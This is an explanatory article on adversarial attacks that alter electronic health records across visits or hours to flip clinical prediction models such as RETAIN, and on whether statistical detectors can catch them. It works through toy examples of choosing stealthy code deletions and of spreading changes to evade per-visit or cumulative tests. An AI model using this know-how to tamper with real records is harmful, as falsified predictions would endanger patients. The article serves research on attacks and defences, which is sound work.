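# Adversarial changes spread across visits in electronic health records, and whether they can be detected

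## Patient records as sequences, and what it means to attack a model that reads them

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital file that a clinic or hospital keeps on a patient, including diagnoses, drugs, procedures, laboratory results, vital signs and written notes. A clinical prediction model takes part of that file and returns a probability, such as the probability that the patient will develop heart failure or die in the hospital. Many of these models are neural networks that read the file in chronological order. The order matters because the same kidney marker reading is more worrying if the marker doubled in two days than if it has held steady for years.

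An attacker can sometimes flip such a network's output with a small, deliberate change to the input. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the earliest work on such attacks to 1988, with spam filters as a target by 2004 and image classifiers by 2013. In a health record, the change might be a swapped diagnosis code or a slightly raised sodium value. Because a record spans many dates, an attacker could split the change into several tiny edits, far apart in the record, none of which looks wrong on its own.

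### Two kinds of record

Take an invented patient, a woman of 68 who sees her doctor twice in one year. At each visit the clinic records a handful of medical codes, here from ICD-9, an international classification of diseases. To the model, a visit is a list of zeros and ones with one place for every code in the vocabulary:

| Medical code | Visit 1 (March) | Visit 2 (October) |
|---|---|---|
| 401.9, hypertension | 1 | 1 |
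| 250.00, type 2 diabetes | 1 | 0 |
| 272.4, high cholesterol | 0 | 1 |
| 786.05, shortness of breath | 0 | 1 |
| 428.0, heart failure | 0 | 0 |

A zero in a patient's record means that a condition was not recorded at that visit, but the patient may still have it. For example, a patient whose diabetes was coded before the summer may have a zero for it in October because nobody coded it then. Unaltered records are full of gaps like this.

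Real vocabularies are far larger than five codes. *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) used 615 groups of codes, with an average of 3.03 codes per visit, so more than 99 percent of the entries in a typical visit are zeros. Its patients, about 264,000 people aged 50 to 80 at the US provider Sutter Health, averaged 54 visits. *MedAttacker* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2021) used insurance claims with around 40 visits per patient, four to five codes per visit and roughly 8,000 to 9,000 distinct codes.

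Now suppose the same woman lands in intensive care. Her record there is a grid of numbers, one row per measurement and one column per hour:

| Measurement | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | … | Hour 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 88 | 91 | … | 104 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 132 | 128 | … | 108 |
| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 1.1 | 1.1 | … | 1.6 |

Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, built grids like this with 6 vital signs and 13 laboratory values over 48 hours, or 912 numbers per patient. Many of those numbers are not measurements, because hospitals don't draw blood every hour, and the researchers filled the gaps with the patient's own average. They also replaced outliers, usually with the last earlier value. They cut long stays to the latest 48 hours and padded short ones at the front. The median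 series was only 32 hours long, so more than half the grids contain padding. They then rescaled every measurement to between 0 and 1.

### One hospital stay is not a history of visits

Sun and colleagues took their data from MIMIC-III, a database that researchers anywhere can use after taking a short course and signing an agreement. Its records come from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) reports 38,597 adult patients and 49,785 hospital admissions between 2001 and 2012, or about 1.3 admissions per adult. The median stay in intensive care was 2.1 days. Nurses verified the vital signs roughly hourly, and the ICD-9 codes were used mainly for billing.

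MIMIC-III therefore has many hours of data per patient but few visits. The same is true of its larger successor from the same hospital, MIMIC-IV. *M3*, a paper on querying MIMIC-IV with language models, gives about 364,600 people and 546,000 hospitalizations, or 1.5 per person. The Sutter Health data has 54 visits per patient.

This matters because much of the evidence on "temporal" attacks rests on 48 hourly time steps of a single stay. Wang, Tang and colleagues, in *RADAR*, reused the grids that Sun and colleagues had prepared, and so did Razmi, Lou and colleagues, in *Interpretation Attacks and Defenses on Predictive Models using Electronic Health Records*. The latter describe a patient's data as a sequence of hospital visits, and then run their experiments on the 48 hours. Hours 31 and 44 of a stay are thirteen hours apart in the same bed. Two clinic visits may lie years apart, with different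 staff writing in different systems. An attack that spreads its changes over the hours tells us something about the model, but it doesn't establish that the same trick works across visits. (The three studies also share one hospital's patients and one cleaning procedure, so their agreement counts for less than three independent results would.)

### How RETAIN reads a history

The RETAIN model is a frequent target of attacks. Choi and colleagues designed it so that a doctor could see which visits and codes drove a prediction, and an attacker can see the same information. The model works in five steps.

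1. The model multiplies each visit's input $x_j$ by a matrix $W_{emb}$ to get a shorter list of numbers, $v_j$. With zeros and ones as input, this amounts to adding up the columns of $W_{emb}$ that belong to the codes present.
2. A recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a running summary along, goes through the visits from the latest back to the earliest. It yields one attention weight $\alpha_j$ per visit. These weights are positive and sum to 1.
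3. A second recurrent network, also reading backward, yields a vector of weights $\beta_j$ per visit, with one value between −1 and 1 for each coordinate of $v_j$.
4. The model adds up the weighted visits, $c = \sum_j \alpha_j\, \beta_j \odot v_j$, where $\odot$ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate.
5. It multiplies $c$ by output weights $W$, adds a constant $b$, and converts the result to a probability.

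Once the attention weights exist, everything after them is multiplication and addition. The score therefore splits exactly into one piece per entry. For code $k$ at visit $j$ the piece is

$$\omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j \, W(\beta_j \odot W_{emb}[:,k]) \; x_{j,k}$$

where $W_{emb}[:,k]$ is the column for that code. Choi and colleagues call $\omega$ the contribution of the entry.

Here is the calculation for the invented patient, with made-up weights and only two coordinates. Let the attention weights be $\alpha_1 = 0.3$ for March and $\alpha_2 = 0.7$ for October, with $\beta_1 = (0.5, 0.4)$ and $\beta_2 = (0.8, 0.5)$. The output weights for heart failure are $W = (2, 1)$ and the constant is $-4.3$. The column for hypertension is $(1, 0.5)$, so its contribution in March is

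$$0.3 \times (2 \times 0.5 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.4 \times 0.5) = 0.36$$

and in October

$$0.7 \times (2 \times 0.8 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.5 \times 0.5) \approx 1.30.$$

The same code counts for more than three times as much at the later visit. With columns $(0.5, 1)$ for diabetes, $(0.2, 0.2)$ for cholesterol and $(2, 1)$ for shortness of breath, the other contributions are 0.27, 0.29 and 2.59. The total is 4.81, and subtracting 4.3 leaves 0.51. For a yes-or-no outcome, the last step amounts to applying the logistic function, which turns 0.51 into a probability of 0.62. This is above the cut-off of 0.5, so the model predicts heart failure.

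Deleting the shortness of breath would lower the probability to 0.11, but that symptom is presumably why she came in. Deleting only hypertension from the March visit lowers it to 0.54, and deleting only cholesterol from the October visit lowers it to 0.55. Deleting both lowers it to 0.46, which flips the prediction. Each deletion looks like an ordinary omission, similar to the one that already left her diabetes out of the October visit.

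That arithmetic holds $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fixed, as Choi and colleagues do deliberately when they explain a prediction. An actual edit changes the input to the two recurrent networks, so the weights change too, and the contribution formula, which is exact for the original record, becomes only approximate. Because the networks run backward in time, an edit to the October visit can alter the $\beta$ vectors of both visits. An edit to the March visit leaves October's $\beta$ unchanged but still shifts October's $\alpha$, since the attention weights must sum to 1.

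Another limitation is that the contribution is zero whenever $x_{j,k}$ is zero, however strongly the model would react if someone added the code. A saliency score handles that case better. *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare*, a survey of explanation methods by Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues (2021), describes the standard version as the size of the output's derivative with respect to an input entry, and that derivative can be large even when the entry is zero. A cruder version removes an entry and measures how much the output changes. Attention weights are coarser, since they show how much a whole visit counts without indicating which code in it is responsible.

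### What counts as an adversarial example, and how large it is

Write $F(x)$ for the label that the target model gives to record $x$, after applying its cut-off. A record $x'$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

$$F(x') \neq F(x) \quad \text{and} \quad D(x, x') < C,$$

where $D$ measures the perturbation and $C$ is the budget. Wang and colleagues use this form. Ye and colleagues add that the model must have been right about the original, which keeps an attacker from getting credit for "fixing" a mistake. Under either version, a patient with a score of 0.51 is much easier to flip than one at 0.95, so the results depend partly on how many patients happen to sit near the cut-off.

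The measured size of an edit depends on the choice of $D$. For example, suppose two edits are made to the intensive-care grid, where values are scaled from 0 to 1. Edit A raises a single creatinine value by 0.30. Edit B raises thirty heart-rate values by 0.02 each, which is two beats per minute if the scale runs from 40 to 140.

| Measure | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of entries changed ($L_0$) | 1 | 30 |
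| Total change ($L_1$) | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Largest single change ($L_\infty$) | 0.30 | 0.02 |

Edit A is smaller than the other edit by the first two measures but fifteen times as large by the third. Attacks on images often limit the largest change, because an image with every pixel slightly altered still looks the same to a person. Razmi and colleagues argue that total change suits health records better because many entries are zero or filled in and carry little information, some measurements matter more than others, and the largest change doesn't capture how a series develops over time. Sun and colleagues want few changes because an attack that alters many entries at once can introduce a new illness into the record, for example by adding both hypertension and heart failure for a patient who had neither.

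Their attack therefore penalizes total change, and they score each result on the largest change and the share of the grid that changed. Three percent of the grid is about 27 entries. In practice, which penalty an attack uses can matter less than whether it uses one. With no penalty on size, Wang and colleagues' attack produced a total change of 3.67 and a largest change of 0.43. Those figures fell to 0.82 and 0.138 with a penalty on total change, and to 0.92 and 0.131 with a penalty on the largest change.

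The size of the largest change to any entry is not a useful measure of an attack on medical codes, because it equals 1 whenever anything changes. Ye and colleagues instead count changed codes, with a budget of five in their main experiment. The average heart-failure patient in their data has about 164 codes, so five is about 3 percent. They count swapping one code for another as a single change, even though it flips two entries in the table of zeros and ones, so budgets from different papers may not be directly comparable.

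Attack success rate is the share of attacked records whose predicted label flips, but the denominator varies. Ye and colleagues divide by the whole test set, including patients the model had already misclassified. If a model classifies 80 of 100 patients correctly and an attack flips 20 of those 80, their method gives a success rate of 20 percent, while dividing by only the 80 correctly classified patients gives 25 percent.

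Other studies report how far the model's overall performance falls, often using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). AUPR summarizes, across all cut-offs, what share of flagged patients have the outcome and what share of patients with the outcome the model flags. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores roughly the frequency of the outcome, so a high AUPR is harder to reach when the outcome is rare. Razmi and colleagues trained RETAIN to predict death on data where about 9.5 percent of patients died, and it reached an AUPR of 0.73. The same model scored 0.92 on the more familiar area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random patient who died gets a higher score than a random survivor.

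### What the attacker knows and what the attacker can touch

The attacks described so far are all evasion attacks, in which someone alters a particular patient's record before a trained model already in use reads it. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data instead, so the resulting model is faulty and may misjudge patients whose records nobody has touched. Researchers have also run poisoning experiments on hospital data, but poisoning requires a different kind of access, and a check on incoming records would come too late to help.

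Evasion attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, as NIST defines it, the attacker has full knowledge, including the architecture and the training data. Access to the parameters matters most in practice because it lets the attacker compute gradients. A single backward pass through the network gives the sensitivity of the output to all 912 entries of a grid. A black-box attacker can only submit records and see the outputs. Testing the same 912 entries one at a time takes 912 submissions, and more if the service returns only a label instead of a probability. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge. They might know the architecture but not the parameters, or they might know how the hospital turns raw records into model inputs, which NIST singles out as important in healthcare. An attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it with full access,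 and hope that the altered record also causes the real model to make an error.

Ye and colleagues argue that black-box attacks are the realistic case, since companies train on private data and offer the model as a cloud service. NIST also calls them the most practical, and treats white-box attacks as a worst-case test. An attacker may also know the defenses, and an adaptive attack takes both the model and the detector into account. NIST wants new defenses tested against strong adaptive attacks, because many earlier defenses worked only against weak attacks.

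None of these labels covers access to the record. An evasion attack needs a person or group that both knows about the model and can change the record. A billing clerk may be able to change codes without knowing that a model exists, while an engineer at the company that sells the model may know every parameter but be unable to write in a patient's file.

### Three meanings of "undetectable"

Researchers describe these attacks as undetectable, imperceptible or stealthy, and the words cover at least three different things.

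Researchers sometimes claim that a clinician reading the altered record would see nothing odd. The idea comes from attacks on images, where the added noise can be invisible. Anyone can read every code in a health record, so a changed entry has to be plausible for the patient instead. Ye and colleagues try to ensure this by replacing a code only with another from the same category. In one of their examples, lumbago (low back pain) becomes cervical syndrome, a neck complaint. They say the altered record still looks reasonable to humans, but they didn't test this with human readers, and a doctor who had been treating the patient's lower back might well question the neck diagnosis.

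Sometimes the claim is that no automatic rule flags the edit. A hospital system might reject a pregnancy code on a man's record or a heart rate of 400. Sun and colleagues, for example, cleaned their data with a range check. It takes the middle half of all values for a measurement and rejects anything more than one and a half times the width of that half beyond either end. If the middle half of heart rates runs from 75 to 95, the rule accepts everything from 45 to 125. An edit from 100 to 102 passes, and so does one from 100 to 120. Range checks look at one value at a time and were designed to catch typing errors and loose sensors.

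The most demanding claim is that a statistical detector does not flag the record, and it holds only for a particular detector at a particular threshold. Wang and colleagues built their detector, RADAR, around an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress clean records and rebuild them. A record that it rebuilds badly is suspicious because it doesn't fit the patterns found in clean ones. RADAR also checks how the target model responds to the rebuilt version. Wang and colleagues set the threshold so that 95 percent of clean records pass, which means 50 false alarms per thousand clean records. *ROAST* (2026) covers several other detectors, including one that compares a record with its nearest neighbors, and reports their recall, the share of altered records they catch, and their precision, the share of alarms that are correct.

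An edit can pass one of these tests and fail another. Edit A, the single jump in creatinine, may fall within the permitted range and still make a kidney specialist order a repeat test. Edit B, which raises thirty heart rates by two beats each, would get past doctors and range checks, but a detector that had learned how heart rate and blood pressure move together might catch it. *Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* (2019) presents an attack called LAVA that needs few changes and "automatically minimizes the likelihood of detection". Making few changes surely helps an attack get past a human reader, but it is much less clear whether it helps against an autoencoder.

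## Theory: what an attacker gains and loses by spreading changes over visits

An attacker must either change a few entries a lot or change many entries slightly. A toy model with six visits is enough to work out the drawbacks of each choice and which detectors it helps the attacker evade. The numbers are invented, and real models are more complicated.

### Six visits and one measurement

Suppose a clinic measures the same blood marker at six visits, and higher values mean higher risk. Let $x_j$ be the value at visit $j$, in standard deviations of the patient's usual variation from visit to visit. The model's score is

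$$s = b + \sum_{j=1}^{6} \alpha_j\, w\, x_j$$

with attention weights $\alpha_j$ of 0.4, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, a feature weight $w = 2$ and a constant $b$. This is RETAIN's sum of contributions, with everything the model has learned about the marker squeezed into $w$. The attention weights sum to 1, as RETAIN's do, and for now they stay fixed when the values change.

The attacker needs the score to fall by 1.2. Lowering the value at each visit $j$ by $\delta_j$ achieves this if $2\sum_j \alpha_j \delta_j = 1.2$, or $\sum_j \alpha_j \delta_j = 0.6$. If the attacker changes only the visit with the most attention, the change has to be 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 standard deviations. If the attacker changes all six visits equally, each change is only 0.6 standard deviations. If the changes are proportional to attention, they are 0.98 at the visit with the most attention and 0.49, 0.37, 0.24, 0.24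 and 0.12 at the other five.

| | Single change | Equal changes | Proportional changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total change | 1.5 | 3.6 | 2.45 |
| Largest change | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.98 |
| Sum of squared changes | 2.25 | 2.16 | 1.47 |

Each pattern achieves its effect with the smallest possible change by one measure. If the budget limits total change, the attacker should spend all of it where a unit of change moves the score most. If it limits the largest change, then once one visit has moved by 0.6, moving the others as far uses no more of the budget. If it limits the sum of squared changes, large changes use disproportionately more of it, so the attacker should change every visit a little and the visits that most affect the score by more.

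Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, describe the same split for spam and malware filters. An attacker with a limit on total change makes a few big changes, while one with a limit on total squared change makes many small ones. They conclude that a model with evenly spread weights is the best defense against the first kind of attacker. In the toy model, attention of 1/6 at every visit would mean that an attacker making a single change needs one of 3.6 standard deviations instead of 1.5.

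*Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (2018) gives the usual explanation of why such models are fragile, which is that tiny changes to very many inputs add up. This explanation applies less well across visits. Because attention sums to 1, an attacker who changes every visit equally must change each one by 0.6, whether the history has six visits or sixty. The explanation does hold within a visit, where changing ten markers of the same weight by 0.06 each would be enough.

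An attacker can also spread the change over only some of the visits. Equal changes must be 1.0 each at the top two visits, 0.8 at the top three, and 0.71 at the top four, so most of the gain comes from the first one or two extra visits. Sun and colleagues measured a curve of this shape on intensive-care data, where the largest change dropped quickly as the attack altered more entries and then leveled off. However, Wang and colleagues got similar results under the two penalties, which suggests that the choice of penalty matters less on a real network than in the toy model.

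### Checking visits one at a time or together

A detector that raises an alarm when the change at any visit exceeds 1 standard deviation catches the single change of 1.5 but misses the other two patterns. However, equal spreading raises the total change from 1.5 to 3.6, and a second detector can use this larger total by summing the deviations over all six visits. If the visits are independent and the detector has the patient's true average, natural variation in the sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.45$. Equal changes therefore shift the sum by 3.6 / 2.45 = 1.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 for the single change.

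That comparison ignores natural variation at each visit, which matters a great deal. About a third of normally distributed values lie more than 1 standard deviation from the average, so a real alarm at that level would go off for 90 percent of unaltered six-visit histories. Suppose instead that each test flags 5 percent of unaltered histories. The share of altered histories it catches is then:

| Test | Single change | Equal changes | Proportional changes |
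|---|---|---|---|
| Largest deviation at any visit | 17% | 12% | 11% |
| Sum of deviations | 9% | 31% | 17% |
| Sum weighted by attention | 23% | 23% | 23% |

When the attacker spreads the changes equally over visits, the chance of detection falls only from 17 to 12 percent with the per-visit test, but rises from 9 to 31 percent with the test on the sum.

The last row is the same in every column because any set of changes that lowers the score by 1.2 has to move the attention-weighted sum by 0.6, however the attacker distributes it. The natural spread of that sum is 0.495, so the shift is always 1.21 standard units. Proportional changes are the attacker's best choice against a hospital that can guess the pattern and pick the best test for it, because even that test then has a shift of only 1.21 standard units to detect. But the weighted sum is the marker's part of the patient's risk score,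 so the test also flags patients who have really improved. How far the score has to fall matters more than the pattern. If the attacker needed a fall of 2.4, the same test would catch 68 percent.

The closest theory comes from steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside ordinary files. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, Ker (2006) asks how someone with many images should distribute a fixed amount of hidden data among them. The answer depends on the investigator's test. If the investigator counts how many images look suspicious, the hider should pack the data into as few images as possible. If the investigator averages the suspicion scores, the distribution makes no difference. Against a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well "altered" and "unaltered" explain the whole batch, the hider should spread small amounts thinly and pack large ones into few images;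 an intermediate spread is never best. Experiments on 14,000 photographs mostly agreed with the theory, but the amounts tested were too large to confirm the advantage of thin spreading.

Hidden data is worth the same in every image, but in the toy model a change of one standard deviation is worth eight times as much at the top visit as at the bottom one. Averaging therefore leaves Ker's hider indifferent to how the data is spread, but puts an attacker who spreads changes evenly over visits at a disadvantage. Knowing the other side's plan helps in both settings. *Pooled Steganalysis in JPEG* (2019) cites a result that an investigator who knows how the hider spread the message can combine the evidence better.

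The choice of test matters more in a large record. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) compares a test on the largest deviation with a test on the sum of squared deviations. To be detected among $p$ entries, a single altered entry has to deviate by roughly $\sqrt{2 \log p}$ standard deviations under the largest-deviation test and $p^{1/4}$ under the sum-of-squares test. For the 912-entry intensive-care grid, these thresholds are about 3.7 and 5.5. The sum of squares is close to the best possible test once more than about $\sqrt{p}$ entries change, here 30, and the largest deviation is best below about $p^{1/4}$, or five entries. For an attack on 27 entries, which falls between these limits, a third method called higher criticism does better than either. It counts the entries that exceed each of a range of thresholds and checks for more than chance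 would produce. These results assume very large $p$ and independent noise, so they are only a rough guide to hourly readings from one patient.

### Checking after every visit

A hospital may also want to check a record as it grows instead of waiting for six visits. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, survey the methods for this. A Shewhart chart tests only the newest observation. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of evidence and resets it to zero whenever it turns negative. If $d_n$ is the amount by which the value at visit $n$ falls below the patient's average, the CUSUM for a suspected drop of 0.6 is

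$$W_n = \max(0,\; W_{n-1} + 0.6\, d_n - 0.18).$$

An unaltered visit lowers the CUSUM total by 0.18 on average before any reset, and an altered one raises it by 0.18. In the survey's example, the average of a noisy series shifts by 0.1 standard deviations after 500 observations. The shift is too small to see on a plot, but the CUSUM raises an alarm 60 observations later.

Patients don't supply observations at that rate. The expected delay is roughly $\log(1/r)/0.18$, where $r$ is the rate of false alarms per visit. At one false alarm per 100 visits, the delay is about 26 visits, far more than the six in the example. At one per 1,000, it is about 38 visits, which is still less than the 54-visit average of the Sutter Health patients. About 5 percent of unaltered 54-visit histories would then set off the alarm. For a long history, a check on the finished record is much stronger. Equal changes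 of 0.6 at all 54 visits shift the plain sum by 4.4 standard units, which a test with 5 percent false alarms would almost never miss.

In *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, Murguia and Ruths (2017) compare two detectors for industrial sensors. One tests each measurement alone, and the other, a CUSUM, accumulates deviations over time, as a detector for health records could do across visits. Their attacker knows everything about the system and pushes it as far as possible without ever triggering an alarm. The CUSUM helped only modestly in a simulated chemical reactor, where the bound on long-run damage was 1.28 times as high under the single-measurement test with both detectors set to 2 percent false alarms. (They also state a factor of at least two for another setting, but their formula gives 1.5 to 2.1.)

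Murguia and Ruths point out another advantage of the CUSUM. To stay just under its threshold, an attacker has to know its current total, which depends on every past reading. That total is hard to find out in a factory, but someone who has the patient's chart open and knows how the detector works can calculate it.

*Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) analyzes a detector that sums squared deviations over a fixed number of recent measurements. Infinitely many patterns of change give the same total, so an attacker has many ways to distribute changes within the window. Changes spaced further apart than the window are never summed together.

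### When adding up the deviations fails

The sum test depends on knowing what is normal for the patient. If the true average lies 0.6 standard deviations below the detector's estimate, an unaltered history looks exactly like one with an equal change at every visit. The same problem arises when a patient's values drift, perhaps because a new drug is slowly working. Ker encountered it with images. For some types, the suspicion scores were slightly too high even with nothing hidden, and the combined tests produced many false alarms. The bias was as small as 0.005 on a scale where 1 means a full image. More data makes this worse, since a constant error adds up just as a constant alteration does.

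Correlation between visits also favors an attacker who spreads changes. Suppose any two visits have a correlation of 0.5, which can happen when the detector has the average for the population but not for this patient. The sum then varies more, and equal changes shift it by 0.79 standard units instead of 1.47. The single change becomes easier to detect because the other five visits help predict the sixth. Relative to that prediction, a change of 1.5 is 1.96 standard units. Xie and colleagues describe a CUSUM for correlated data that similarly evaluates each observation relative to earlier ones. In the toy model, this correlation reverses the earlier result, making the equal changes harder to detect than the single one.

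A plain sum of the deviations can miss changes in opposite directions. If the attacker lowers the top visit by 1.71 and raises the visit with the least attention by 1.71, the score still falls by 1.2 and the deviations sum to zero. The change at the top visit is 0.21 larger than the single change was, and there is a second conspicuous entry, so a per-visit test or a sum of squares would be more likely to catch the attack. An attacker may also make changes in opposite directions without intending them to cancel, because RETAIN's $\beta$ values can be negative and the same marker may raise the score at one visit and lower it at another.

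Detectors can also look for changes that are all in the same direction. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) presents a test that prevents an attacker from keeping every deviation on one side, even if each is below the threshold. In the toy model, all six values fall below the patient's average in 1.6 percent of unaltered histories and in 15 percent of those altered by equal changes.

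Unaltered visits lower a CUSUM's running total, which is a weakness attackers can exploit. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) describes attackers who pause long enough to keep the total below the threshold and then resume. This works best where the operator has set a high threshold to limit false alarms. Hospitals might well do this, given how many alarms their staff already deal with.

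Finally, spreading has an advantage that the fixed-attention arithmetic leaves out, because an edit can change the model's attention. Suppose all six values start at 1, so the marker contributes 2 to the score, and the attacker lowers the value at the top visit to −0.5. If attention to that visit stays at 0.4, the contribution falls to 0.8, as planned. If the edit also causes attention to that visit to drop to 0.3, the contribution falls only to 1.1 and the attack fails. If the attacker instead lowers all six values to 0.4, the contribution is 0.8 however the model divides its attention. This is exact only when the patient's values were equal to begin with.

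### Medical codes can't change by a little

The analysis so far assumes that the attacker can lower a value by a fraction, such as 0.6 or 0.12, but a medical code is either present or absent. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) states formally that if inputs are categories and the budget counts changed entries, no adversarial example exists for any budget below 1. Spreading changes to medical codes can therefore only mean making a few whole changes per visit, at more visits.

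If the attacker targets a diagnosis code of weight 2 that appears at all six visits instead of the blood marker, deleting it at the top visit lowers the score by 0.8, which is not enough. Deleting it at the top two visits lowers the score by exactly 1.2. An attacker who leaves the top visit unchanged has to delete the code at all five others to lower the score by the same amount.

Total change, squared change and the number of changes separated the three patterns earlier, but they are now all the same number, so comparing them no longer helps. The useful comparison is how ordinary each altered record looks. Suppose the clinic forgets to enter this code at 30 percent of visits, independently each time. Then 58 percent of six-visit histories lack it at least twice, but only about 1 percent lack it five times or more. Two deletions at the visits with the most attention would pass for normal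 omissions, but five deletions elsewhere would not. With codes, then, concentrating changes on the visits that matter most can also be less conspicuous.

Finding the best set of changes is also harder. An attacker can adjust continuous values a little at a time by following the gradient, but has to choose among combinations of codes. There are about 930 million ways to delete five codes from a record of 164, the average for Ye and colleagues' heart-failure patients. The choice is still easy in the toy model, because the effects add up and the attacker can take the largest ones first. In a real network, one deletion changes the attention on everything else, so the best pair may not include the best single change.

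Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data*, describe the general problem as NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. They draw on weak submodularity, a loose form of diminishing returns under which picking the best remaining change at each step comes reasonably close to the best set. The defender's task of proving that no small set of changes can flip a given prediction is also NP-hard, according to Bao, Han and colleagues in *Towards Understanding the Robustness Against Evasion Attack on Categorical Data*. But an attacker needs to find only one set that works, and a quick way of ranking the candidates may be enough.

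## LAVA: choosing what to change with saliency and attention

The Longitudinal AdVersarial Attack (LAVA) quickly ranks candidate changes to a patient's medical codes. Of all the attacks in this field, it comes closest to making small edits over many visits that nobody notices. Sungtae An, Cao Xiao, Walter Stewart and Jimeng Sun presented it in 2019 in *Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data*. They built it for binary codes, not for measurements such as heart rate.

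### The saliency map

Jin and colleagues classify LAVA as an attack based on attention and on JSMA, the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues published in 2016. JSMA is a loop:

1. Compute the derivative of the model's outputs with respect to every input entry.
2. Convert the derivatives into saliency scores for the label that the attacker wants.
3. Change the entry with the highest score.
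4. Start again with the altered input, and stop when the label flips or the budget runs out.

If the attacker wants label $t$, and $F_i$ is the probability that the model gives to label $i$, the saliency score of code $k$ at visit $j$ is

$$S_{j,k} = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_{j,k}} \left| \sum_{i \neq t} \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_{j,k}} \right|$$

provided that raising the entry makes label $t$ more likely and the other labels less likely. Otherwise the score is zero. With only two labels, the probabilities sum to 1, so their derivatives are equal and opposite and the score is just $(\partial F_t / \partial x_{j,k})^2$. Ranking by saliency is then the same as ranking by the derivative. This version of the rule is for adding codes. For deleting them, the attacker looks for derivatives of the opposite sign.

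The invented patient from the first section, with a predicted heart failure probability of 0.62, shows what the ranking does. Her record contains five codes that an attacker could delete. With the attention weights held fixed, they rank as follows:

| Code to delete | Derivative of the score | Probability after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Shortness of breath, October | 2.59 | 0.11 |
| Hypertension, October | 1.30 | 0.31 |
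| Hypertension, March | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| High cholesterol, October | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Diabetes, March | 0.27 | 0.56 |

A saliency ranking puts the most powerful edit first, even when it is also the most conspicuous. Here the attack deletes shortness of breath from the October visit, which flips the label, so the loop ends after one change. It never tries the two less noticeable omissions that also flipped her prediction, hypertension in March and cholesterol in October.

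The sign of the derivative matters too. Diabetes is missing from her October visit, and the derivative for that empty entry is 0.91. An ordinary saliency map uses absolute values, so it would rank the entry third in the whole record, but adding diabetes would raise her predicted risk. Jin and colleagues note that the absolute value hides whether an entry is evidence for or against the prediction. That is tolerable when the map is meant to explain a model, but an attacker needs to know whether a change will raise or lower the predicted risk.

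Derivatives are also only approximate for codes, because they describe tiny changes, and deleting a code changes its value from 1 to 0. For shortness of breath, the derivative predicts that the probability will fall by 0.61, but it actually falls by 0.51. For cholesterol, both figures are about 0.07. The ranking is still correct in this example, but in a real network a large jump can also change the attention weights, which is a good reason to recompute everything after each change.

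### Does high attention attract changes or repel them?

The derivatives in the table already include attention. In RETAIN, the derivative of the score with respect to an entry is the visit's attention weight $\alpha_j$ times a term for the code, so an attacker who follows the gradient automatically favors visits with high attention. LAVA uses attention a second time. An and colleagues write in their abstract that it picks and modifies features by "jointly modeling a saliency map and attention mechanism". They don't state there whether higher attention makes an entry more or less likely to be chosen, and there is a decent argument for each.

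An attacker who wants to make as few changes as possible could multiply saliency by attention, which further concentrates the edits on the visits that most influence the prediction. An attacker worried about human readers might instead favor visits with low attention. RETAIN's designers meant doctors to look at its attention weights, so high attention in effect highlights a visit. Edits to a visit that the doctor has no reason to reread seem less likely to be noticed.

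Suppose the attacker leaves shortness of breath alone because its absence would be too obvious. Multiplying the other derivatives by attention (0.7 for October, 0.3 for March) gives one order, and multiplying them by one minus attention gives another:

| Code to delete | Attention attracts | Attention repels |
|---|---|---|
| Hypertension, October | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| High cholesterol, October | 0.21 | 0.09 |
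| Hypertension, March | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Diabetes, March | 0.08 | 0.19 |

Both rules start with hypertension in October. If the attacker needs a second change, the rule that favors attention places it in October too, while the other rule places it in March. So the choice of rule determines whether LAVA tends to concentrate its changes in a few visits or spread them out.

Watson and Al Moubayed write in *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning* that LAVA's saliency score steers it away from features that a human expert would easily notice. This fits a design that steers changes away from entries with high attention, but it's odd to credit saliency, which measures how the model reacts and contains no information about doctors. For the invented patient, the entry with the highest saliency is also the one whose absence a doctor would be most likely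 to notice. If LAVA does avoid conspicuous entries, something other than plain saliency must be responsible, and attention is the obvious candidate.

That reading conflicts with An and colleagues' aim of making a minimal number of changes, because avoiding high attention makes this harder. In the six-visit toy model, avoiding the visit with the most attention raised the number of deletions from two to five. A method could balance the two aims, for example by avoiding high attention only when several entries have similar saliency, but neither the abstract nor the later descriptions of LAVA describe such a balance.

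Attention is also an unreliable measure of how much a code affects the prediction. Jin and colleagues caution against reading an attention weight as an entry's contribution, since the weight applies to the model's internal summary of a visit and not directly to the codes in it. Gradients measure a code's effect more directly. It would make sense for an attacker with gradients to use them to find the most effective changes, and to use attention for concealment, where a rough guide to what a doctor will look at may be good enough.

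### "Minimizes the likelihood of detection"

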